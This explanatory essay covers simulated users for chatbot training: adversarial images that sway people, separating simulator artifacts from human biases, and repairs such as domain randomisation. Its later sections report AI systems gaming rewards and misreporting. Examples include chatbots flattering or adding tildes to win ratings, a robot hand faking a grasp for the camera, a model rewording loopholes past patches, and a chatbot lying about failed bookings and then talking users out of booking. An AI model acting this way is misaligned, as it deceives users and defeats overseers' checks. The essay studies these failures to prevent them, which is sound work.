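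People who agree to take part may be more trusting than those who refuse, and anyone who expects a trick will be more alert than an ordinary user. Debriefing participants soon afterward also prevents researchers from measuring the manipulation's effects over months. But skipping consent doesn't necessarily yield better evidence. After complaints about a secret University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

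Studying existing records exposes nobody to anything new. The records can cover millions of people, real stakes and long periods, which no ethical experiment on a harmful exploit could match. They usually lack random assignment, so they are most useful when something unrelated to the users determined who encountered the exploit, such as a software update that reached some regions a week before others. Developers can then compare the regions over that week. But if the exploit is new, the records may contain nothing like it, and developers would have to run a mild or low-stakes test instead.

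## What adversarial images show about transfer from machines to people

Vision researchers can often take an image that a program optimised against a model and show it to people at full strength, because misreading a picture of a cat harms nobody. Developers of simulated users have to avoid the equivalent test.

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a vision model misclassifies it. In the best-known example, a faint pattern of noise makes a model label a panda as a gibbon. To find such a pattern, a program calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's output, adjusts the pixels slightly to make the wrong label more likely, and repeats. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, and a limit on how much each value may change keeps the new picture close to the original.

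Experiments have shown that people are only partly immune to these patterns, though researchers long assumed they were fully immune. If they were, the model's response would be as clear a simulator artifact as the one behind the tildes. Because the immunity is only partial, adversarial images are a good check on the tests described so far.

### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues built images to fool ten models at once, because an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the models' input roughly as the eye does. They changed pixels by up to 32 levels. People could notice the changes, but anyone with time to look would not mistake a cat for a dog. In the experiment, 38 people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two labels, such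 as "cat" and "dog".

As a control, the researchers turned the noise pattern upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture. In tests on two models that weren't used to make the images, the flipped pattern changed the models' answers less than 1.5% of the time, while the upright pattern fooled them 57% to 89% of the time.

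People also made more errors with the upright pattern. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimates the increase in the same data at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.66. But 50 other people who sorted cats from dogs with no time limit also made more errors with the upright pattern (13.5% against 8.9%), and the researchers concede that part of the original effect may have arisen because this pattern hid more of the animal.

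Masking can't easily explain another of the 2018 results. Elsayed and colleagues took a picture of, say, an aeroplane, altered it by up to 40 levels to make models classify it as a dog, and asked people to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted answer more than half the time, although hiding parts of an aeroplane shouldn't favour either answer.

### Without the time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. In their most careful experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture side by side. The researchers had altered one copy to make models classify it as, for example, a cat, and the other to make them classify it as a truck. In some blocks they asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. A person who just picked the clearer copy would give the same answer to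 both questions, so image quality can't explain a difference between the answers.

People chose the copy that the models favoured 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The published effect size, a partial eta squared of 0.25, is large by convention, but it measures how consistent the shift was across people, each of whom made many choices, rather than how far their choices moved.

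With changes of only 2 levels, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time ($d$ = 0.18). A network that hadn't helped to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. The transfer ratio from that network to people is

$$\frac{52-50}{85.3-50} \approx 0.06$$

By comparison, the adversary trained on a model of human choices in the two-square game had a ratio of 0.76. Some of the difference may come from inattention, which pulls people's choices towards 50%.

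If each person had made only one choice, a study would have needed about 4,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. Detection depends as much on the question people are asked as on the sample size. When people had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels. A frequency-based test using this task would therefore have pointed to an artifact, while the side-by-side comparison revealed a human tendency that the network exaggerated about eighteenfold.

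How strongly an image swayed people was also only weakly correlated with how strongly it swayed an unattacked network (0.13 to 0.29 across the three untimed experiments). A developer who knew which images worked best on the network would therefore have known little about which worked best on people.

### Images that only a model can recognise

Adversarial images show that a model can treat two pictures differently when people see them as the same. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for pictures that a model treats as the same but people see as different. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced almost the same activity at one stage of a model as a real photograph did. All later stages then responded to the two images in nearly the same way, so the model gave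 them the same label.

People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They did well on images matched at a model's early stages but were close to guessing on those matched at the last stages of standard models, many of which looked like static. Sounds made from speech-recognition models gave the same pattern of results.

If a simulated user had this kind of flaw, a policy could replace a good reply with gibberish and keep its score. Developers who only check whether the simulator overreacts to small changes would miss the flaw. They also need to check whether the simulator ignores large ones.

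Other models had trouble with the same images that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that much of the problem was specific to each model. In this case, testing the exploit on other simulators would have exposed the problem.

### Models trained to resist attacks

Developers can make a vision model more robust by creating adversarial images during training and teaching the model to give them the same labels as the original images. Feather and colleagues found that this training made the matched images easier for people to recognise, while training with random noise of the same size didn't. People still couldn't recognise many of the images from the models' late stages.

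In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether attacks designed against robust models work better on people than attacks designed against ordinary ones. They compared versions of one network that differed only in how much adversarial training they had received. They used each version to alter pictures of animals, then showed people each altered picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine categories.

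Images made with the standard version had almost no effect on people. With the best robust version, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Letting people look longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. People still needed changes about twice as large to be affected as much as a similar robust model.

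These changes were fairly large. The researchers limited the total change to each picture, and at the limit used for those figures, the typical pixel changed by about 20 levels. Random changes of the same total size don't affect what people see, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size.

The people may not have been wrong. If an attack on a robust model adds a faint but recognisable dog to a picture of a frog, "dog" may be a fair answer. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) raises the same doubt about changes of at most 8 levels. It reports informally that attacks on one robust system "not infrequently" changed what people saw too, although benchmarks count every such case as the model's error. Similarly, a reply that wins over both a robust simulated user and real people may be a better reply rather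 than an exploit.

Two other studies from 2025 also favour robust models. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, people classified images generated from a robust network more easily than those from a standard one. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* reports that, in models of human brain activity, targeted changes followed brain-like patterns in the robust versions but not in the standard ones.

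### Where robust models still differ from people

The newest evidence is less encouraging. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four leading robust models to generate 1,008 images, each of which two of the models classified differently. For example, one model might confidently label an image a lion while the other labeled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

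Each of the four models agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made to split it from another model. The four rates had to average 50% because every image set one model against another and people had to side with one of them. But one model could still have done much better than the others. In a simulation, a model whose categories matched people's would have scored about 86%, roughly as well as the majority of other participants predicted each person's choice.

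A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these models, the more robust ones weren't noticeably closer to people. Feather and colleagues had also found no clear link between how robust a robust model was and how recognisable its images were.

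Reznik and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the earlier successes because robust training keeps a model's label stable only under tiny changes to real photographs. It doesn't directly control how the model labels images that differ more from those photographs. A simulated user trained to resist small tricks could have the same limitation.

### Guessing a mistake and making it

Other evidence that people share machines' mistakes depends on the task people were given. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) asked people to "think like a machine" when looking at images that a vision model had misclassified. One set contained 48 abstract patterns that a model had labelled with high confidence as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Choosing between the model's label and a random one from the same set, people picked the model's 74% of the time.

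People can correctly guess a machine's mistake without being inclined to make it themselves. The blog post *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* makes this point about an experiment with altered handwritten digits. Participants knew that the machine had misread each digit and had to say what the machine had mistaken it for. Their success shows that people can work out what misled the machine, but it doesn't show that they process images the same way.

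Zhou and Firestone partly anticipated the objection. In another experiment they asked people "What is this?", and people agreed with the model about as often as when they were asked to guess its answer. But they still had to choose one of 48 labels, however poorly it fitted. Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, so a person could pick "dog" from a list without mistaking the cloud for an animal.

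The size of the agreement is also disputed. Zhou and Firestone reported that about 90% of people agreed with the model more often than chance when choosing from 48 labels. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that matching the model on just two of the 48 images was enough for a person to be counted in that 90%. About 45% of people choosing labels at random would have met the same standard. The average person matched the model on about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them.

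Dujmović and colleagues also varied the wrong answers that people could choose from. When these were random, people chose the model's label for 49.8% of the adversarial images, where chance was 25%. When the wrong answers also fitted the image, such as a lighter or a table lamp for a glowing orange curve that the model had labelled a volcano, agreement fell to 28.5%. People had apparently been ruling out labels that didn't fit. The researchers picked the harder alternatives by eye, which may have biased the test against the model, but the model had chosen "volcano" from a thousand labels with over 99% confidence.

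Developers can make the same mistake when they test an exploit on people. If they ask raters which of two replies a simulated user would prefer, the raters might well pick the one with the odd row of tildes, but that wouldn't show whether the tildes improve the raters' own opinion of the reply. Raters should judge the replies for themselves, with an option to say that neither is better.

### What went with transfer

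Fooling several models at once is the least reliable sign that an image will affect people. Elsayed and colleagues thought it was important because the changes to one picture of a cat looked less dog-like as the number of models fell from ten to one. They didn't test this on a group of people. Dujmović and colleagues tested people on images that at least nine of ten standard networks labelled alike. When the alternative labels were well matched, people chose the networks' label less often than chance. Those networks probably shared many flaws.

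The evidence for the role of robust training is stronger, because Gaziv and colleagues varied it while keeping the network's design the same. The version with a moderate amount of robust training affected people more efficiently than the versions with less or more.

In all three of Veerabadran and colleagues' untimed experiments, the bias also grew as the limit on pixel changes rose from 2 to 16 levels. Size alone wasn't enough, since large changes made with a standard network hardly affected people in Gaziv's study. Imitating the eye mattered less than Elsayed and colleagues had suspected, since Veerabadran and colleagues found no reliable benefit from the blurring layer.

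### From perception to persuasion

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both the 2018 and 2023 studies, gives a broader warning in the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. If a program can find a tiny change that sways a vision model and slightly sways people, future AI might find text, sound or video that manipulates particular people far more effectively. That possibility is a reasonable motive for research, but the image experiments show only that tiny changes made to sway a vision model can also slightly sway people.

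People in those experiments had no good reason to choose either answer. Neither copy of an omelette looks like a cat, so a faint signal could influence the choice. Someone deciding whether to trust a politician or stop taking a medicine has other information to rely on, and the same signal might then have no effect, much as people still recognised the animals in altered pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such changes could make a face seem more trustworthy.

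They reply that the effect, though small, could still be reliable across a population. Suppose ten million people see an altered picture and 5% of them are so undecided that nothing else affects their choice. A shift of 2 percentage points among them would change 10,000 decisions. But this assumes that the effect carries over from cat-likeness to the decision and lasts until people make it, and the experiments tested neither assumption.

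Tailoring the attack to one person may add less than the talk suggests, at least for images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes an attempt to steer individuals' choices with images that fall between two categories. Fitting the model to one person raised its accuracy by about 2%.

The image studies also don't show whether the exploits that still work on a simulated user after robust training are more likely to work on people. Developers could test this with a harmless exploit, such as mild flattery, by training one rating model normally and another to resist known tricks, optimising replies against each, and comparing how people rate the results. If the vision findings carry over, the replies optimised against the robust model should sway people more, and some of them may be better replies.

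## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

Developers who run these tests will often find that the results disagree. An exploit may work on the simulated user under exactly the conditions a human bias predicts, yet people may ignore it. Or people may fall for it too, but for a different reason. The developers still have to decide whether to repair the simulator, retrain the policy, or both.

### Combining the results

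| Do people respond? | Does the simulator's response depend on the same conditions as the human bias? | Likely verdict | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A human tendency, possibly amplified | Compare people and the simulator at several strengths |
| Yes | No | A simulator artifact, although the exploit works on people anyway | Find out what people are responding to |
| Hardly ever or never | Yes | A weakness of a small minority, or an artifact that resembles a human bias | Test more people, especially those most likely to be susceptible |
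| Hardly ever or never | No | A simulator artifact | Confirm with a positive control that the participants were paying attention, then repair the simulator |

"Never" applies only if the study was large enough to rule out an effect that matters. A study of 100 people that found no effect doesn't belong in the bottom half of the table yet. Each part of a mixed response needs its own row.

When the two results conflict, the developers should use the frequency result to judge whether the exploit is a danger to people and the mechanism result to judge how far to trust the simulator on anything else. If some raters like the tildes because they look like an official seal, the developers should stop the chatbot from printing them. They should also fix the simulated user, which might not respond to a real seal at all.

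### When almost nobody responds

The hardest case is a response that is rare in people but follows a human pattern. Real people sometimes respond in ways that look too extreme to be human. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines groups of real conversations in which a chatbot could have seriously distorted a user's view of reality, most often by flattering the user and agreeing with what they already believed. In the most common pattern, users sought out the distortions and built on them, and conversations escalated in most of the groups. The paper shows that distortion was possible, but doesn't confirm that anyone's beliefs changed. Still, a developer who sees a simulated user make wilder claims after every compliment can't rule out that a real person would do the same.

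Bayes' rule shows how much a failed search for people on whom an exploit works should count. In an invented example, a flattering chatbot persuades a simulated user to hand over its whole budget in an investment game. The developers start with a 30% probability that the exploit works on some people, perhaps because three of the last ten exploits they found on this simulator did. They then run mechanism tests, whose results are four times as likely if the exploit works on some people as if it is a simulator artifact. This raises the probability to 63%. Then 150 people play the game with pretend money, and none hands over the budget.

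If the exploit is an artifact, finding no responders is certain. If it works on a share $p$ of people, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{150}$. The odds that the exploit is human are therefore

$$\frac{0.3}{0.7}\times 4\times (1-p)^{150}$$

| Susceptible share, if the exploit is human | Chance of no responders among 150 | Probability that the exploit is human | Susceptible people among a million users, if it is |
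|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 8% | 20,000 |
| 0.2% | 74% | 56% | 2,000 |

Finding no responder among the same 150 people nearly settles the question if the expected share of responders is 2%, but hardly affects it if the expected share is 0.2%. At 0.2%, the developers would need to test about 1,740 people and find no responder to bring the probability below 5%.

An exploit that is unlikely to work on humans also isn't necessarily safe to ignore. Multiplying the last two columns gives an expected 1,500 susceptible users per million in the first row and 1,100 in the second. The first exploit is probably an artifact, but its expected number is higher because it would affect ten times as many people if it did work on humans.

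In practice the developers won't know which share to assume. If they consider 2% and 0.2% equally likely beforehand, the probability that the exploit is human is 40%. If it is human, there is a 94% probability that the share is 0.2%.

The factor of 4 is the weakest number in the calculation because it depends on the developers having recorded their predictions before running the tests. If they picked the bias afterwards, the factor may be close to 1, which would lower the 56% to 24%. The calculation also depends on responders being recognisable and the sample being representative.

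### What each mistake costs

The probability at which developers should act depends on what they lose by being wrong. Let $F$ be the cost of treating an artifact as a human weakness and $M$ the cost of dismissing a human weakness as an artifact. Treating the exploit as human has the lower expected cost when its probability is above

$$\frac{F}{F+M}$$

For a company training a product, $M$ is usually much larger. If a false alarm costs $20,000 in extra training and a missed exploit costs $1 million in harm to users, the threshold is about 2%, so the company should act on both rows of the table. The threshold rises if the suspect behaviour is useful. Removing a line of tildes doesn't harm users, but removing all encouragement from a tutoring chatbot might make it worse for the students who need encouragement.

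A team measuring a danger has less reason to favour one mistake over the other. If it reports artifacts as dangers, others will spend money on problems nobody has and may ignore its next warning, but nobody will prepare for a real danger that it dismisses. The team doesn't have to choose a verdict. It can report a 56% chance that about 2,000 users in a million are susceptible and a 44% chance that none are. This is more informative than reporting the average of about 1,100, which is wrong in either case.

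For a scientific claim about people, a false positive is usually the worse mistake. A researcher who considers a false claim 19 times as bad as a missed finding needs a probability of at least 95% that the claim is true, and no probability in the example is near that. The evidence should also come from people, because a simulator that resembles them on other tasks can fail where a study most needs it. In the replication of 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss, the share of main effects that language models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

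### Refitting and counterexamples

The most direct repair for an artifact is to refit the simulator to human data that includes the exploit, but developers should first check which part is broken. *AutoSim* (2026), a project on simulated users of search systems, found that its language model judged search results well, ranking systems in nearly the same order as official human assessments. But the model behaved very differently from real users when it played one. It wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and its queries almost never retrieved the passages that real users' queries did. Better prompts couldn't close this gap. Changing the model's weights did, and a bias in the evaluation disappeared only after that change. Refitting the judge as well could have damaged a part that already worked.

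Refitting can also make the simulator more useful for training. Across eight environments, agents trained with *MIMESIS*, a simulator that learned from human conversations, outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user. They did so with all nine user models that weren't used in training either group, which shows that they hadn't merely adapted to one simulated user. Those nine models were also simulators, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer these agents.

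Developers without enough human data to refit anything can combine simulators with different faults. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and narrowed the gap by pairing complementary simulators. This works better for behaviours that a simulator misses than for ones it wrongly adds. If tildes gain 60 points on one simulator and none on the other, for example, an even mix still gives them 30.

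Developers can make a narrower repair by adding training examples that contradict the artifact. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models this way, the average gap between the models' preference rates and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10. The models' disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon.

But disagreement rose for the two features that the models hadn't overvalued, from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists.

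The labels should therefore match what people choose. If people are indifferent to tildes, the reply with tildes should win in half of the pairs. A rating model trained on data in which replies with tildes always lose might mark down replies that need one, such as instructions that contain a file path.

### Randomising what has no basis in reality

Refitting and counterexamples both require developers to know what the policy might exploit. A method from robotics requires less of this knowledge. In the 1990s, researchers used artificial evolution to design robot controllers, repeatedly scoring a population of controllers in simulation and breeding from the best. Many controllers that did well in simulation failed on real robots because they relied on errors in the simulation.

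Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, proposed dividing a simulation's features into those based on reality and those that exist only because the program needs some value. The designer varies features of the second kind at random between trials, so that only controllers that ignore them do well every time. The designer also varies the realistic features slightly, by about as much as their simulated values might be off.

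One of Jakobi's robots had to drive down a corridor past a lamp on one side, then turn towards that side at the junction. The simulation took about 300 lines of code. It modelled an endless corridor instead of a realistic junction, and treated the sensor readings at the junction as having no basis in reality. The evolved controllers still worked reliably on the real robot.

The variation has to happen between trials as well as during them. In an earlier experiment, Jakobi and colleagues added extra noise to every trial. Because the noise was always there, controllers learned to use it and failed on the real robot, where it was missing.

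Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations*, review the modern version, called domain randomisation. Engineers vary properties such as friction, mass, motor delays and lighting, and train the policy to do well on average:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\xi$ for the simulator's settings, and $J(\theta,\xi)$ for the policy's expected score under those settings. Varying the settings too little has no benefit, and varying them too much prevents the policy from learning. In one project, a program widened each setting's range until the score dropped too far, and the resulting system solved a Rubik's Cube with a robotic hand. Fixed ranges need no data from real robots but usually produce worse policies than ranges that engineers adjust to such data.

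*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the method to AI agents that use software tools. It replaces noisy sensors with noisy text, faulty motors with temporary tool errors, and visual clutter with irrelevant tools. For simulated users, *LOGIGEN* provides some evidence that variety helps. The agent trained on the less predictable customer earned lower rewards in training, but with a different simulated customer its performance held steady or improved and eventually surpassed the other agent's. But raising the temperature varies everything the customer says, so the experiment doesn't test Jakobi's distinction between realistic and baseless features.

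The tilde chatbot's developers could apply that distinction by removing any line of punctuation that ends a reply and adding a random one before the simulated user rates it. The chatbot's own choice of punctuation would then have no effect on its score. They could also randomize other features that shouldn't matter, such as the labels on answer options, without testing whether each one is a problem.

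Rule-based simulators contain arbitrary numbers that developers can vary too. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation of drifting tastes, for example, the recommender learned to push users towards a fixed point at 270 degrees. If that point differed between users, the recommender couldn't learn one number for everyone. It might still learn to find each user's firmest taste, but real people may have firm tastes too.

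Developers have to centre the range of effects on the human value, which is zero for tildes. If they let the effect vary between 0 and 60 points, the average in the formula is still a gain of 30, and the chatbot will keep printing tildes.

### How accurate the simulator has to be

A simulation can be wrong in many places without causing problems, provided that a policy can't gain from the errors. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi evolved controllers for a robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. Modelling leg collisions or the belly dragging along the ground would have been very hard, so the simulation was accurate only when the robot walked properly. It even let legs in the air push the robot along a little. The best strategy was still to lift any leg that was moving the wrong way as high as possible, which also works in reality, and the controllers transferred successfully to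 the real robot.

By the same reasoning, a simulated user for training a chatbot doesn't need to predict exactly how people react to gibberish or threats, as long as it never rewards the chatbot for producing them. But a team that wants to measure a danger, such as how many people a manipulative chatbot would sway, needs a simulator that is accurate when the chatbot behaves badly.

Jakobi warned that a designer who treats too many features as baseless, and so randomises them, may leave too little for any controller to succeed with. With simulated users, the more serious risk is randomising something real. If developers wrongly treat the response to praise as baseless and randomise it, the simulator will show no effect of praise on average. The chatbot will then look harmless in every later simulated test, while its praise still adds 12 points to real people's ratings.

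### Correcting the size of a real tendency

When a simulator exaggerates a human tendency, its developers should reduce the simulated response rather than randomize it. The praising chatbot's developers would reduce the effect of praise from 60 points to about 12. Because people may tire of heavy praise, the developers should match the human response at each level of praise instead of dividing every effect by five. If their study puts the human effect between 4 and 20 points, they can draw a value from that range for each simulated user. This follows Jakobi's advice to vary realistic features by about as much as they might be wrong.

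Removing the simulated user's weakness to flattery means the chatbot gains nothing by flattering it. But the chatbot may still flatter for other reasons, such as habits from earlier training, and a simulated user immune to flattery would never reveal the effect. The company may also train the chatbot further on feedback from real users, who still have the weakness, and the simulator couldn't be used to predict what the chatbot would learn from them.

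Developers can keep the weakness in the simulated user without rewarding the chatbot for exploiting it. For example, they could let praise raise the simulated user's rating by a realistic amount, then subtract that amount when they calculate the reward, so that the chatbot has no incentive to flatter. An error in the estimated amount would leave some incentive, so they should still check how much the trained chatbot flatters.

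Sometimes researchers can instead change what people see. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviours, describes a simulated robot hand that learned from people who watched it through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A simulated judge with perfect depth perception would have hidden this problem.

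### Exploits that appear after a repair

Fixing an artifact can expose a human exploit it had hidden. When the chatbot uses tildes, 90% of its replies already get top ratings, so praising the user can add at most 10 percentage points, and the chatbot may never learn to do it. Once the developers fix the simulated user's response to tildes, the figure falls back to 30%, and praise can add 60 points. The next chatbot may well learn to flatter. So the fact that the first chatbot didn't flatter was not evidence that the simulated user, or people, would resist flattery.

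*AI Finds A Way* describes similar sequences in games. In hide-and-seek, the hiders first learned to grab a wall and run away forever behind it. After the researchers enclosed the playing area and penalised leaving it, both teams developed real strategies with blocks and ramps, and then the seekers found a bug that let them ride on top of boxes. In a version of StarCraft II that rewarded damage, the agents let enemies' shields recover so that they could do more damage. When the researchers fixed that, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

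A fix that targets the visible behaviour can leave the exploit in place. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five simulated systems of rules, patching loopholes as the model found them. Scores mostly peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many later plans used the same trick, reworded to comply with the patch. Similarly, penalising the words "excellent question" would probably teach the praising chatbot to write "great point" instead.

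The replacement behavior may also be harder to notice. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. In a booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. A user who was lied to eventually discovers the missing ticket, but one who was talked out of booking may never suspect anything.

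*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that existing methods typically either require the misleading feature to be identified in advance or apply a single fix without monitoring for later exploits. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, discusses updating the evaluator as the policy changes. That helps with artifacts, but if developers automatically train the simulated user to resist whatever the policy discovers, they will gradually remove its human weaknesses too. They should classify each new exploit as an artifact or an exaggerated human tendency before repairing it.

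After every repair, the developers should check that praise still affects the simulated user about as much as it affects people, and that tildes have no effect. They should then train a new policy from the original starting point, look for new exploits, and run the tests again on any they find. General safety benchmarks are a poor substitute for these checks. When Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety data into training, even a 75% share did little to reduce the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, though its benchmark scores improved. The developers also need to read conversations like those the policy trained on, including ones with the few users it may have learned to single out.
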